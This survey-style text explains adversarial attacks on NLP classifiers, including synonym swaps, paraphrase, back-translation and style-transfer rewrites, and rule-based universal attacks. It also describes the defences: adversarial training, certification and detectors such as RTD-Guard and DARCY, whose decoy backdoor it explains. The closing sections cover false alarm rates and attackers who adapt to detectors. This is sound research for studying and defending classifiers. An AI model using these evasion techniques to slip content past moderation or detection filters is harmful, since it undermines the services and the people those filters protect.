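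Synonym attacks don't reliably produce readable text. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it could fully understand texts altered by LBA. The answer was yes for 68% of IMDB reviews, 38% of MR sentences and 16% of AG News items. A language model's answer is a rough measure, and they give no figure for unaltered texts. But the result fits the earlier finding by Chen, Gao and colleagues that BERT-Attack removed most of the malicious meaning from abusive posts.

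Names are a particular problem because different names can have similar embeddings. The attacks compared in the GAversary paper, for example, replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities. An advertiser couldn't accept a similar change to a brand name. The attacker could exclude important words from substitution, but the search would then have fewer options, and the published success rates would no longer apply.

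### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training uses an attack to improve the classifier. Its goal is to choose weights that

minimise the average, over all training texts x with label y, of the largest loss L(y, f(x′)) that any permitted alteration x′ of x can cause.

The attack searches for the alteration with the largest loss, and an ordinary training step then lowers that loss. The weights change at every step, so old attacks may stop working and new ones may appear. A thorough version therefore repeats the search throughout training. A version that uses less compute runs the attack once, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and retrains.

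The version that takes less computation has produced mixed results. Jin and colleagues used it to raise BERT's accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement in a similar experiment. Hauser and colleagues compared both versions with a simpler method that replaces important words with randomly chosen near neighbours during training.

| Training method | TextFooler's success on AG News | TextFooler's success on Yelp | Training time on AG News |
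|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 90% | 19 minutes |
| Attack run once | 56% | 95% | 45 hours |
| Attack repeated during training | 35% | 60% | 160 hours |
| Random near neighbours | 52% | 30% | 5.5 hours |

Repeating the attack gave the best result on AG News but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 94.6% to 92.8%. On Yelp, the researchers had to stop training that version early, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

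Random swaps probably help because many attacks rely on rare words. The typical word that TextFooler removed from AG News items appeared 736 times in the training data, while its typical replacement appeared 18 times. A classifier is less likely to make errors on a word that appeared in more contexts during training.

Hauser and colleagues then added a vote. The classifier processes eight copies of each text, with 40% of the eligible words randomly replaced in each copy, and adds up the outputs. This cut TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both data sets. However, TextFooler had chosen its substitutions by querying the classifier without the vote. A real attacker would query the whole system, and the researchers leave open how well the vote would work in that case.

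Training a classifier on examples from one attack also gives uneven protection against other attacks. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested SEP-Attack on BERT classifiers trained on *HotFlip* examples. The attack's success rate fell from 59% to 33% on AG News, but only from 99% to 85% on IMDB.

All these methods assume that the altered texts keep their labels. If the training data labels the "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" as praise, the classifier learns something false, as it can when retrained on triggers. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained on changed characters instead because word swaps so often alter the meaning. They cite an earlier attack that did so 56.5% of the time. They trained the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and can also sort news items by topic. This training raised its accuracy on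 AG News from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character.

### Proving that no swap works

A classifier that resists known attacks after adversarial training might still fail against a better one. For certified robustness, the defender lists the permitted replacements for each word, then proves that no combination of them changes the classifier's answer for a given text. Testing every combination is impractical, because a text with 20 replaceable words and five options for each has about 95 trillion versions.

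For a linear classifier, a few additions are enough to prove that no combination of permitted synonym swaps changes the label. Suppose a review contains "great", "nice" and "slow", which contribute +2.0, +1.0 and −0.5, so the total is +2.5 and the label is "positive". Among the permitted replacements, the lowest contributions are +0.8 for "great", +0.3 for "nice" and −0.9 for "slow". The worst possible total is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.9 = +0.2, so the label stays "positive" whichever swaps are made. If a replacement for "great" that contributed only +0.5 were also permitted, the worst total would be −0.1, and the attack would succeed.

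Neural networks need a more elaborate method, such as interval bound propagation. For each number in a word's embedding, the defender takes the lowest and highest values among the permitted replacements. The defender then calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each number in the next layer, and continues to the last layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted replacement can change the prediction, and the text is certified. The share of test texts that are correctly classified and certified is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy under any attack that uses only the table.

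The intervals are often wider than necessary because the method treats numbers as independent even when they aren't. Suppose two numbers in a layer are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the method gives it an interval from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a text that is safe, although it never certifies one that isn't. In 2021 Hauser and colleagues wrote that these methods did not yet scale to large models and data sets.

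A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it stays correct. If the table lists "girl" as a replacement for "kid", a certified classifier must give the same answer for both, even on sentence pairs where the swap changes the correct answer. A stricter table avoids this problem but leaves out swaps that an attacker could use.

A table of single-word substitutions can't cover paraphrases, because it only replaces words one for one, in the same positions. The proof for "the acting was superb" might cover "the performing was excellent", but not "I couldn't fault anyone in the cast".

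## Paraphrase attacks: rewriting the whole sentence

A paraphrase attack rewrites a whole sentence or passage to try to make the classifier err while preserving the meaning. Unlike synonym substitution, it can change the word order, grammar and style. For example, "The acting was superb" and "I couldn't fault anyone in the cast" share only the word "the", so comparing them word by word reveals almost nothing about what the attacker did.

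Paraphrasing gives the attacker less control than synonym substitution, where they can test one word at a time and keep the swaps that help. Most paraphrase attacks produce complete rewrites and try them on the classifier until one works, so their success depends heavily on the quality, variety and number of rewrites.

### Back-translation

The simplest way to get a paraphrase is to translate a sentence into another language and back, because the second translation generates the wording anew. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, did this with Czech. They tested the ten most probable back-translations of each SST sentence on a recurrent network. At least one of the ten caused an error on 20.2% of all the sentences. The classifier's accuracy was about 83%, so the attack succeeded on about 24% of the sentences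 it had originally classified correctly.

Back-translation tends to keep the original grammar and change individual words. In one review, an actor's "frailty" became "weakness" and "ruthlessness" became "recklessness", which changed the classifier's prediction. The attacker needs no queries to prepare a back-translation, but it resembles synonym substitution and can damage the meaning in the same way. Crowd workers gave the original label to only 68% of the back-translations that had fooled the classifier.

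### Choosing the syntax

To get more variety, Iyyer and colleagues built a generator that lets the attacker choose the structure of the new sentence. They started with more than 50 million sentence pairs produced by back-translation and used a parser to label the grammatical structure of each sentence. They then trained a network to produce one sentence of a pair, given the other sentence and the desired structure.

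The attacker only has to supply a template, such as "prepositional phrase, comma, subject, verb phrase". One network expands the template into a full sentence structure, and a second writes the paraphrase. With this template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier classified the original correctly but not the paraphrase, although almost every word is the same.

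The syntactic attack tried ten templates per sentence, picked at random from the 20 most common, and broke 41.8% of the SST sentences, an attack success rate of about 50%. Workers gave the original label to 77% of the successful paraphrases. Multiplying the success rate by this 77% suggests that the attack both fooled the classifier and kept the label for about 39% of the sentences it had classified correctly, compared with about 17% for back-translation. The gap was smaller on a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, where the syntactic attack broke 33.8% of the pairs and back-translation broke 20.4%. The labels survived in 78% of cases for the syntactic attack and 81% for back-translation.

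The attack chose its templates without any information from the classifier, so a search that used it might do better. But many templates don't suit a given sentence. One turned "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A template with too few slots can also drop a clause, and in a film review that clause may contain the reviewer's opinion.

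Retraining on paraphrases built from the same templates reduced the share of broken SST sentences from 41.8% to 31.4% without lowering accuracy on the original texts. Iyyer and colleagues note that the result shows robustness only to the templates they used.

### Semantically equivalent adversaries

Both of these attacks rely on a fairly crude filter to remove bad paraphrases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used the translation models themselves to judge whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. They call a rewrite that passes this test and changes the prediction a semantically equivalent adversary. The score for a rewrite x′ of a sentence x is

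S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

P(x′|x) is the probability of getting x′ by translating x into French and Portuguese and back, and P(x|x) is the probability of getting the original sentence back. If these are 0.005 and 0.02, the score is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. The division matters because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is spread over all of them, so even a good paraphrase has a low P(x′|x).

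The attacker tries the rewrites on the classifier until one changes the prediction or their scores fall below a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0008, the value that best separated the rewrites that crowd workers accepted from those they rejected. A rewrite can therefore pass even if it is a thousand times less probable than the original.

Very small edits were often enough to change a model's answer. A reading-comprehension model answered "What has been the result of this publicity?" with "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" was shortened to "What's", it answered only "teacher misconduct".

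In 26% of cases, the best-scoring automatic rewrite of a film review sentence fooled a simple sentiment classifier and, according to at least ten raters, kept the meaning. Crowd workers who wrote their own rewrites, with ten attempts each and immediate feedback, managed 25%. When workers instead chose from the five best-scoring automatic rewrites, the rate rose to 33%. These rates are lower than many in the literature, but they count only rewrites that both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning. The scoring is the weak point, since a better rewrite was often further down the list.

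### Rewriting rules as universal attacks

An attacker or a tester can turn individual paraphrases into general rules. Ribeiro and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They find the shortest stretch of words that changed, such as "what" to "which" when "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?"
2. They propose several versions of the rule, some with neighbouring words and some with parts of speech in place of particular words.
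3. They discard rules that, by the translation score, preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. Replacing every "what" with "which" fails this test because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?" Replacing "what" only before a noun passes.
4. They select the rules that together cause the most errors, skipping any that affect the same texts as a rule already chosen.
5. A person checks the remaining rules.

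Changing "what" to "which" before a noun flipped 3.9% of the correct answers from a model that picks one of four answers to a question about an image. When "What kind of floor is it?" became "Which kind of floor is it?", the model's answer changed from "wood" to "marble". None of its training questions began with "which". The same change flipped 1% of a reading-comprehension model's answers. In film reviews, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions.

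Such a rule is a universal attack made of paraphrases, and it can be reused like a universal trigger. But it adds no out-of-place phrase, so an operator who counts repeated phrases would see only questions that begin with "which", as many ordinary questions do. The rule is weaker than a trigger because it applies only to texts that contain its pattern and changes the prediction for only some of those. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" flipped the prediction for about two-thirds of positive reviews.

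Combining rules flips more predictions. Twenty-six people with graduate training in the field each approved up to ten of the automatically generated rules, and these flipped 14.2% of the correct answers about images and 10.9% of the correct sentiment predictions. Rules the same people wrote themselves flipped 3.0% and 3.3%. However, the participants accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 rules proposed for image questions, compared with 17.3 of 20 for film reviews. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which can alter a question's meaning.

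Rules are also easy to defend against once the defender knows them. A service could normalise texts before classifying them, for example by changing "which" back to "what". Ribeiro and colleagues instead applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. Errors caused by the rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews, with hardly any change in ordinary accuracy. The researchers tested the retrained models only on the same rules.

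### Changing the style

Style-transfer attacks rewrite a text in another style, for example by turning "the acting was superb" into "verily, the players did perform most wondrously". *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) traces the idea to Qi and colleagues, who observed in 2021 that style is irrelevant to many classification tasks. A review is equally positive in the style of a tweet or the King James Bible, but a classifier trained on ordinary reviews may have seen very few in biblical style. The attacker generates versions in several styles and keeps one that the classifier gets wrong. A later method described in the survey uses style transfer to give a search algorithm more candidates.

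The attack assumes that the label doesn't depend on style, which is false if the task is to identify an author or to tell formal from casual writing. Changing the style may also change the sentiment, because praise rewritten in mock-biblical language can sound sarcastic. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which studies attacks on training data, suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may have changed the true label of some sentences.

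An odd style is also easy to notice, so this attack suits cases where only a program reads the text. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as one of several tests for filters that screen requests to image generators, and reports that existing filters often fail these tests.

### When two models disagree about distance

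All these attacks need a rewrite that changes a lot for the classifier and little for whatever checks the meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a problem involving two models, the target classifier and a "proxy" that measures similarity. The attacker looks for the rewrite x′ that solves

maximise ‖e_M(x′) − e_M(x)‖, subject to ‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η.

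Here x is the original text, e_M(x) is the vector the target computes for it just before the final layer, and e_P(x) is the proxy's vector, scaled to length 1. The double bars denote vector length, so the expressions measure how far each model's vector moves. The attacker's budget, η, is the largest movement allowed in the proxy's vector. A budget of 0.1 is equivalent to requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.995.

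The theory treats a rewrite as a small step u from the original, with one number for each way the text can change. The squared movement is about uᵀAu in the target and uᵀBu in the proxy, where the matrices A and B record how strongly each model responds to each kind of change. The largest possible ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu is λ*, the top generalised eigenvalue of A and B. If the proxy's vector can move by at most η, the attacker can move the target's vector by at most η√λ*.

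Suppose a text can change in two ways, by becoming more formal or by having its clauses reordered. One unit of formality moves the proxy's vector by 2 and the target's by 1. One unit of reordering moves the proxy's by 0.5 and the target's by 2. In each model, the two movements are at right angles. If the budget limits the proxy's movement to 0.1, the attacker can use 0.05 units of formality, which moves the target's vector by 0.05, or 0.2 units of reordering, which moves it by 0.4. The ratio of the target's squared movement to the proxy's is 1/4 for formality and 4/0.25 = 16 for reordering. λ* is the larger ratio, 16, and 0.1 × √16 = 0.4, the same movement as reordering produces.

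Moving the target's vector a long way changes the label only if the vector crosses the boundary between labels. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away. If reordering moves the vector straight towards it, any budget above 0.05 is enough. If reordering moves the vector parallel to the boundary, it has no effect on the label, and the attacker can only use formality, which moves the vector by at most 0.05. The general condition for a flip is η√Σ > γ, where γ is the distance to the boundary and Σ is the largest squared movement towards the boundary per unit of squared budget.

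The theory assumes that a text can change continuously in the direction of any nearby paraphrase, so that an attacker can go a tenth of the way towards a rewrite and each model responds in proportion. Real text has no sentence a tenth of the way from "what color" to "which color". Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari present the continuous directions only as a local approximation. They also assume that the proxy responds at least slightly to a change in any direction, because otherwise the attacker could change the target's response without using any of the budget.

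The problem doesn't include the true label, so a large λ* means that the two models disagree about how much a change matters, but the proxy may be the one that is wrong. The experiments on synonym substitution showed that similarity scores barely change when a word is replaced with its opposite. If a rewrite turns a rise in profits into a fall and the proxy fails to detect the difference, the target is correct to change its label. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) argues that the main risk in finance is a classifier that ignores such small but decisive changes, rather than one that is oversensitive.

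Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. They used a published attack in which a language model rewrites each sentence, and kept up to 40 rewrites for each of 185 sentences. At the largest budget, the theory predicted that an attacker could flip 97% of the sentences, but the rewrites flipped only 39%. The prediction allows blends of several rewrites, which may not correspond to any sentence. It also assumes that the target keeps moving at the same rate, but in their experiments the movement levelled off.

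The theory was better at ranking sentences by how easily they flip. Its estimate of the budget needed to flip a sentence distinguished sentences that had a successful rewrite within a typical budget from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.91. However, the estimate uses the target's vectors for the same rewrites, so this result shows how well the estimate summarises a finished attack and is weaker evidence that it could predict a new one.

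### Weak or effective?

Researchers disagree about how dangerous paraphrase attacks are. Zhu and colleagues write that word-level attacks best balance effectiveness and stealth, and call them the most prevalent threat to systems in use. They tested their detector only on word-level attacks, so their paper has no evidence for this comparison. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari start from the finding that paraphrases can reliably fool financial classifiers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments.

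| Attack | Target classifier | Rewrites per text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-controlled paraphrase (Iyyer and colleagues) | Recurrent network, film reviews | 10 | about 50% |
| Back-translation (Iyyer and colleagues) | Recurrent network, film reviews | 10 | about 24% |
| Language-model paraphrase (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari) | FinBERT, financial news | 4 | 11% |
| | | 25 | 31% |
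| | | up to 40 | 39% |
| Back-translation (Ahmed and colleagues) | Five Bangla classifiers | 1 | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase (Ahmed and colleagues) | Five Bangla classifiers | 1 | 15.3% |

The FinBERT rows show that allowing more attempts raises the success rate substantially, but with diminishing returns. If every rewrite had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 11% with four rewrites would imply about 52% with 25, but the actual rate was 31%. Some sentences evidently flip easily, while almost no rewording works on others.

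The success rate also depends on the paraphrase generator. On the same film reviews and with the same number of attempts, changing the syntax succeeded about twice as often as back-translation, and more of its successes kept their true label. A success rate for "paraphrase" is therefore hard to interpret unless the generator is named.

Success rates can differ even more between targets. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), the language model GPT-3 rewrote negative financial sentences and succeeded close to 99% of the time against a method that only looks up words in a list, which fails once those words are gone. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used the newer GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, which learn from whole sentences. On the same collection of financial news, the rewrites changed 30% of FinBERT's predictions and 22% of FinGPT's, according to the blogger tommijohnsen's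 summary in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. On two other collections, FinBERT's rates were 54% and 50%. Both models relied on words such as "up" and had trouble when a sentence gave only the numbers.

Similarity thresholds are hard to compare because each depends on the model that computes the score. Iyyer and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both set theirs at 0.7 but used different encoders, and the threshold of 0.0008 in the work on rewriting rules is a ratio of probabilities. The choice of threshold can also change the result within one experiment. In the FinBERT test, the success rate for the same set of rewrites ranges from 0% at the strictest settings, where none qualified, to 39%.

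### The Bangla benchmark

Nearly all this work is on English, but Ahmed and colleagues attacked five sentiment classifiers on four collections of Bangla text, mostly from social media. One of their attacks used a Bangla paraphrasing model, and the other used back-translation through English. The word-swapping attacks did better than either, at 32.1% for TextFooler and 54.2% for BAE. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that their own attacks have to produce a fluent, faithful sentence, while the word-level attacks are designed only to flip the label.

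That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is also between a single rewrite and attacks that try many substitutions per text. Some back-translations were identical to the original, which used up the only attempt. Ahmed and colleagues suggest generating several rewrites and keeping the most effective one. BAE's lead is also weak evidence about attacks that preserve meaning, because raters accepted so few of its English swaps.

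All these rates come from adversarially trained classifiers, which could have made the paraphrases look weaker. But in a separate test on one classifier without such training, the paraphrase attack succeeded about 13% of the time and back-translation 14% to 18%, so the training probably isn't the main reason for the low rates. Training on paraphrases also gave no special protection against them. The paraphrase attack succeeded 16.4% of the time after training on paraphrases, compared with 15.4% after training on back-translations and 14.1% after training on all the attacks together.

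The choice of classifier made more difference. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, was the hardest to fool with every sentence-level attack. Paraphrases succeeded against it 9.2% of the time, compared with 18.9% for BanglishBERT, a model made for Bangla mixed with English.

No human raters checked whether the Bangla rewrites kept their meaning, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that their similarity score can be too high for very short texts. In one of their successful back-translations, a comment meaning roughly "in a word, extraordinary" became "this is unbelievable", and the prediction changed from positive to neutral. They count the meaning as unchanged, but a reader who saw only the second version could reasonably label it neutral too.

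## Automatic detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector runs alongside the target classifier and flags texts that look altered. The service can then discard a flagged text or send it to a moderator. Synonym swaps and triggers usually leave traces that a detector can find, but a faithful paraphrase leaves few. Most detectors don't change the classifier, so they avoid the side effects of adversarial training. Their main drawback is that they flag some ordinary text by mistake.

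### Improbable wording and rare words

The simplest detector computes a text's perplexity with a language model, often GPT-2, and flags the text if the value is above a threshold. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that this works better than guessing but not well enough to be useful. On IMDB reviews, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine texts caught 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks. It caught only 25% of the attacks by TF-adj, the version of TextFooler with the strict filters of Morris and colleagues. This detector is no more dependable against fluent triggers, which can have lower perplexity than genuine text.

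Rare words are a better clue. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often words occurred in a classifier's training data. On IMDB, a typical word that PWWS removed had occurred about 1,000 times, and a typical replacement about 80 times. Their detector, FGWS, tries to undo such swaps by replacing every rare word with a more common word of similar meaning. It then runs the classifier on both versions and flags the text if confidence in the original prediction falls by more than a set amount.

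In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a sentence praising a romantic comedy. The classifier's prediction went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. FGWS happened to put both original words back, which restored the 99.9% positive prediction.

FGWS caught 76% of PWWS's successful attacks on IMDB reviews while wrongly flagging 9% of unaltered reviews. On the much shorter SST sentences, it caught 66% and wrongly flagged 11%. The method depends on the attacker choosing rare words, which attackers usually do but don't have to.

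### Unusual internal representations

Yoo and colleagues proposed a detector called RDE, which examines the vector that the classifier computes just before its final layer. They collect these vectors for the training texts, compress each one from 768 numbers to 100, leave out the outliers, and fit a bell-shaped distribution to the vectors for each label. If a new text has the vector z and the predicted label k, its density is proportional to

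exp(−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)).

Here μₖ is the average vector for the label, and Σₖ measures how much the vectors vary in each direction. RDE flags texts with low density.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and those for positive reviews were centred on (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. A text at (3, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, and the expression gives 0.61. A text at (2, 0.5) is closer to the centre in plain distance but five standard deviations away, and the expression gives about 0.000004. The second text is far more suspicious because genuine positive reviews vary so little in the second number.

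RDE needs no examples of attacks, but it needs access to the classifier's internals. A company has that access for its own classifier, but perhaps not for one it rents from a vendor. While wrongly flagging 10% of genuine texts, RDE caught between 88% and 99% of the attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDB, depending on the attack. On SST it caught only 48% to 66%, which Yoo and colleagues suggest may be because its sentences are short.

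### Predictions that depend on a few words

An attack such as TextFooler stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so the wrong prediction often depends on a few replaced words. If a detector hides those words, the classifier tends to return to its original prediction.

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) presents WDR, a detector that hides each word of a text in turn. Each time, WDR takes the classifier's score for the label the classifier gave the full text and subtracts the highest score for any other label. A negative result means that hiding that word changes the prediction.

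In their example, a review calls a film the "worst trash" and a "sick joke". The classifier labelled it negative with a margin of 6.89. Hiding "worst", the most important word, cut the margin to 3.43 but didn't change the label. An attack then changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier labelled the review positive with a margin of 4.02. Hiding either new word switched the label back to negative, with the margin falling to −3.64 without "tough" and −2.75 without "silly".

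A second classifier, trained on such margins from 1,500 genuine and 1,500 altered reviews, decides whether a review has been altered. It caught 95.2% of PWWS's attacks on IMDB and wrongly flagged 10.5% of genuine reviews. A more cautious threshold raised these figures to 98.4% and 17.7%. WDR did much worse on single-sentence reviews, where one word often determines the prediction even in genuine reviews. It also has to run the first classifier once per word.

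*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) reduces the number of runs by using the gradient to find the few words that most influence the prediction and masking them all at once. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a step in which a language model fills in the masked positions.

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how far a text's vector representation moves when they mask a word. On average, it moved about twice as far for altered texts as for genuine ones. The ratio was almost the same when they masked random words, so an altered text's representation seems to be unstable as a whole. When they used the gradient to choose which words to mask, their detector classified between 76% and 97% of texts correctly, depending on the attack, the data set and the target classifier. But the detector learns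 from examples of attacks, and when they trained it on an attack that changes characters and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

### RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, also masks words but chooses them in a different way. It uses part of ELECTRA, a language model trained as a pair of networks. One network replaces about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the other learns to recognise the replacements. Since a synonym attack also replaces words with plausible alternatives, Zhu and colleagues use the second network as it is, without further training. The detector works as follows:

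1. ELECTRA estimates, for every token, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It runs the target classifier on the original text and on the masked version, and records the confidence in the label predicted for the original.
4. It squares the difference between the two confidences and flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which means that the confidence has changed by more than 0.3.

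In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's prediction changed from "Sci/Tech" to "World" with 54% confidence. With the suspicious tokens masked, the classifier was 96% confident in "Sci/Tech", which leaves at most 4% for "World". Masking therefore lowered the confidence in "World" by at least 0.50, and the square of that drop is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

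Masking the words that fit worst is less likely to cause false alarms than masking the most influential words. The most influential words in a genuine review often express the opinion, so masking them can change the prediction and set off the detector. The words that fit worst in genuine text tend to be names and rare terms, which affect the prediction less. When Zhu and colleagues masked more words per text, GradMask's results got worse, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved.

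They compared the detectors on texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, which covers four attacks (TextFooler, TF-adj, PWWS and BAE) on BERT classifiers for three datasets (AG News, IMDB and Yelp). The table gives each detector's lowest and highest results across the 12 combinations of attack and dataset.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate | Time for 2,444 news items |
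|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63–0.89 | 14–70% | 123 seconds |
| FGWS | 0.70–0.91 | 62–91% | 78 seconds |
| RDE | 0.94–0.98 | 84–99% | 64 seconds |
| WDR | 0.95–0.98 | 91–100% | 384 seconds |
| GradMask | 0.94–0.98 | 91–100% | 168 seconds |
| RTD-Guard | 0.97–0.99 | 96–100% | 35 seconds |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than 0.024. Its gain in speed is more impressive, as is its ability to work without access to the classifier's internals or examples of attacks.

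These results apply only to synonym swaps, because Zhu and colleagues did not test paraphrases or universal triggers. A good paraphrase may contain no badly fitting word for ELECTRA to detect, so there is little reason to expect an AUC of 0.97 on paraphrases. The comparison also leaves out SST, the part of the benchmark where the older detectors did worst. Masking five tokens in a 16-word sentence would remove almost a third of it, quite possibly including the words that express the writer's opinion.

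### Decoys for trigger searches

A universal trigger gives the defender another option, because the attacker has to search for it and the defender can influence what the search finds. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* describes a detector, DARCY, that plants decoy phrases in the classifier:

1. For each label, the defender chooses decoy words, such as "queen gambit" for "positive".
2. The defender adds these words to copies of some negative training texts, labels the copies "positive", and trains the classifier on them together with the ordinary data.
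3. The defender trains a second network to recognise, from the output of the classifier's last layer, texts that contain a decoy or a phrase with a similar effect.

This is a backdoor that the classifier's owner installs. An attacker who searches for words that make the classifier label negative reviews as positive will probably find "queen gambit" or something close to it, because no other phrase works as well. The second network then flags every text where the attacker uses the phrase. The decoys barely affected the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary text, although a genuine negative review of the series *The Queen's Gambit* might be misclassified or flagged as an attack.

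With five decoys per label, DARCY caught 95% to 100% of texts containing triggers found by the ordinary search, across three types of classifier and four data sets. The false positive rate varied much more. On AG News, it was 0.1% for BERT but 11% for a convolutional network, an older design that detects short word patterns.

The paper also tests attackers who know more or search differently.

| Attacker | Result |
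|---|---|
| Skips the 20 best candidates at each step, without knowing about the decoys | DARCY catches 2–88% of attacks with one decoy per label and 72–100% with five |
| Knows that decoys exist and trains a copy of the detector to avoid them | Detection falls almost to zero with one decoy but mostly exceeds 98% with ten or more |
| Trains a copy and also skips the best candidates | Detection falls by up to 20 percentage points with five decoys or fewer, but holds up with 15 |
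| Has the actual detector and includes it in the search | Detection falls sharply with one decoy and with five |

More decoys therefore protect against an attacker who has to guess, but not against one who has a copy of the detector. All these attackers used the word-by-word search. A trigger produced by a phrase generator or found by counting words in the training data might never come near a decoy. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* reports that detectors for universal triggers have received little study, so there are few alternatives to DARCY. It proposes one based on the loss of individual tokens.

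### False alarms when attacks are rare

In most of these experiments, about half of the texts were attacks. A real service might see one attack in a thousand messages, and this changes what a detector's alarm means. If p is the share of messages that are attacks, the share of alarms that are correct is

p × true positive rate / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 10%, roughly RTD-Guard's level in the comparison, catches 980 attacks. It also flags 99,900 of the 999,000 innocent messages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. At one minute per alarm, moderators would need about 1,680 hours to check a day's alarms.

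The next table shows what would happen if the service could lower the false positive rate and still catch 980 attacks.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

The false positive rate a service can tolerate depends on what it does with flagged messages. If moderators can check 2,000 messages a day, the limit is about 0.1%. If the service deletes flagged messages automatically, even a rate of 0.01% means deleting 100 innocent messages a day. A higher rate is tolerable where attacks are common. If one review in ten on a shopping site were an attack, about half of the reviews flagged by the same detector, with its 10% false positive rate, would be attacks. A service can also run the detector only on messages from suspicious senders, which raises the share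 of attacks among the texts it checks.

Published results at such low rates are scarce. Yoo and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 10% for all their comparisons and wrote that the field should adopt a stricter standard as detectors improve. At rates of 1% and 5%, Mozes and colleagues found that FGWS caught between 34% and 90% of attacks on IMDB and between 32% and 67% on SST. Moon and colleagues measured the share of genuine texts that GradMask would wrongly flag in order to catch 95% of attacks. For a RoBERTa classifier, it was 5.6% for TextFooler on AG News, 35% for BAE on AG News and 62% for BAE on SST.

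The lowest false positive rate is DARCY's 0.1% with BERT on AG News, where it caught 95% of the ordinary triggers. In the example above, it would catch 954 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. But the public test sets are too small to measure such low rates precisely. AG News has 7,600 test items, so a false positive rate of 0.01% would mean less than one false alarm.

A small test can also hide the problem if it alters only the attackers' texts and leaves everyone else's unchanged. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) inserted invisible characters into human writing as well, and detectors of machine-written text flagged up to 98% of the human documents.

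### When the attacker knows the detector

The detection rates for synonym swaps come from attacks that took no account of the detector. The argument that an adaptive attacker would do much better has four premises:

1. The attacker knows which detector the service uses, or can find out.
2. The attacker can include the detector in the search for an adversarial example.
3. Among the possible alterations, some fool the classifier, pass the detector and keep the true label.
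4. The attacker can find one of these at an acceptable cost.

The usual argument for assuming that attackers know the detector is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) applies it to filters for abusive posts, on the grounds that the designs are often public and attackers can infer or steal the rest. Secrecy probably still delays attackers, but they can learn a good deal by seeing which of their messages get through.

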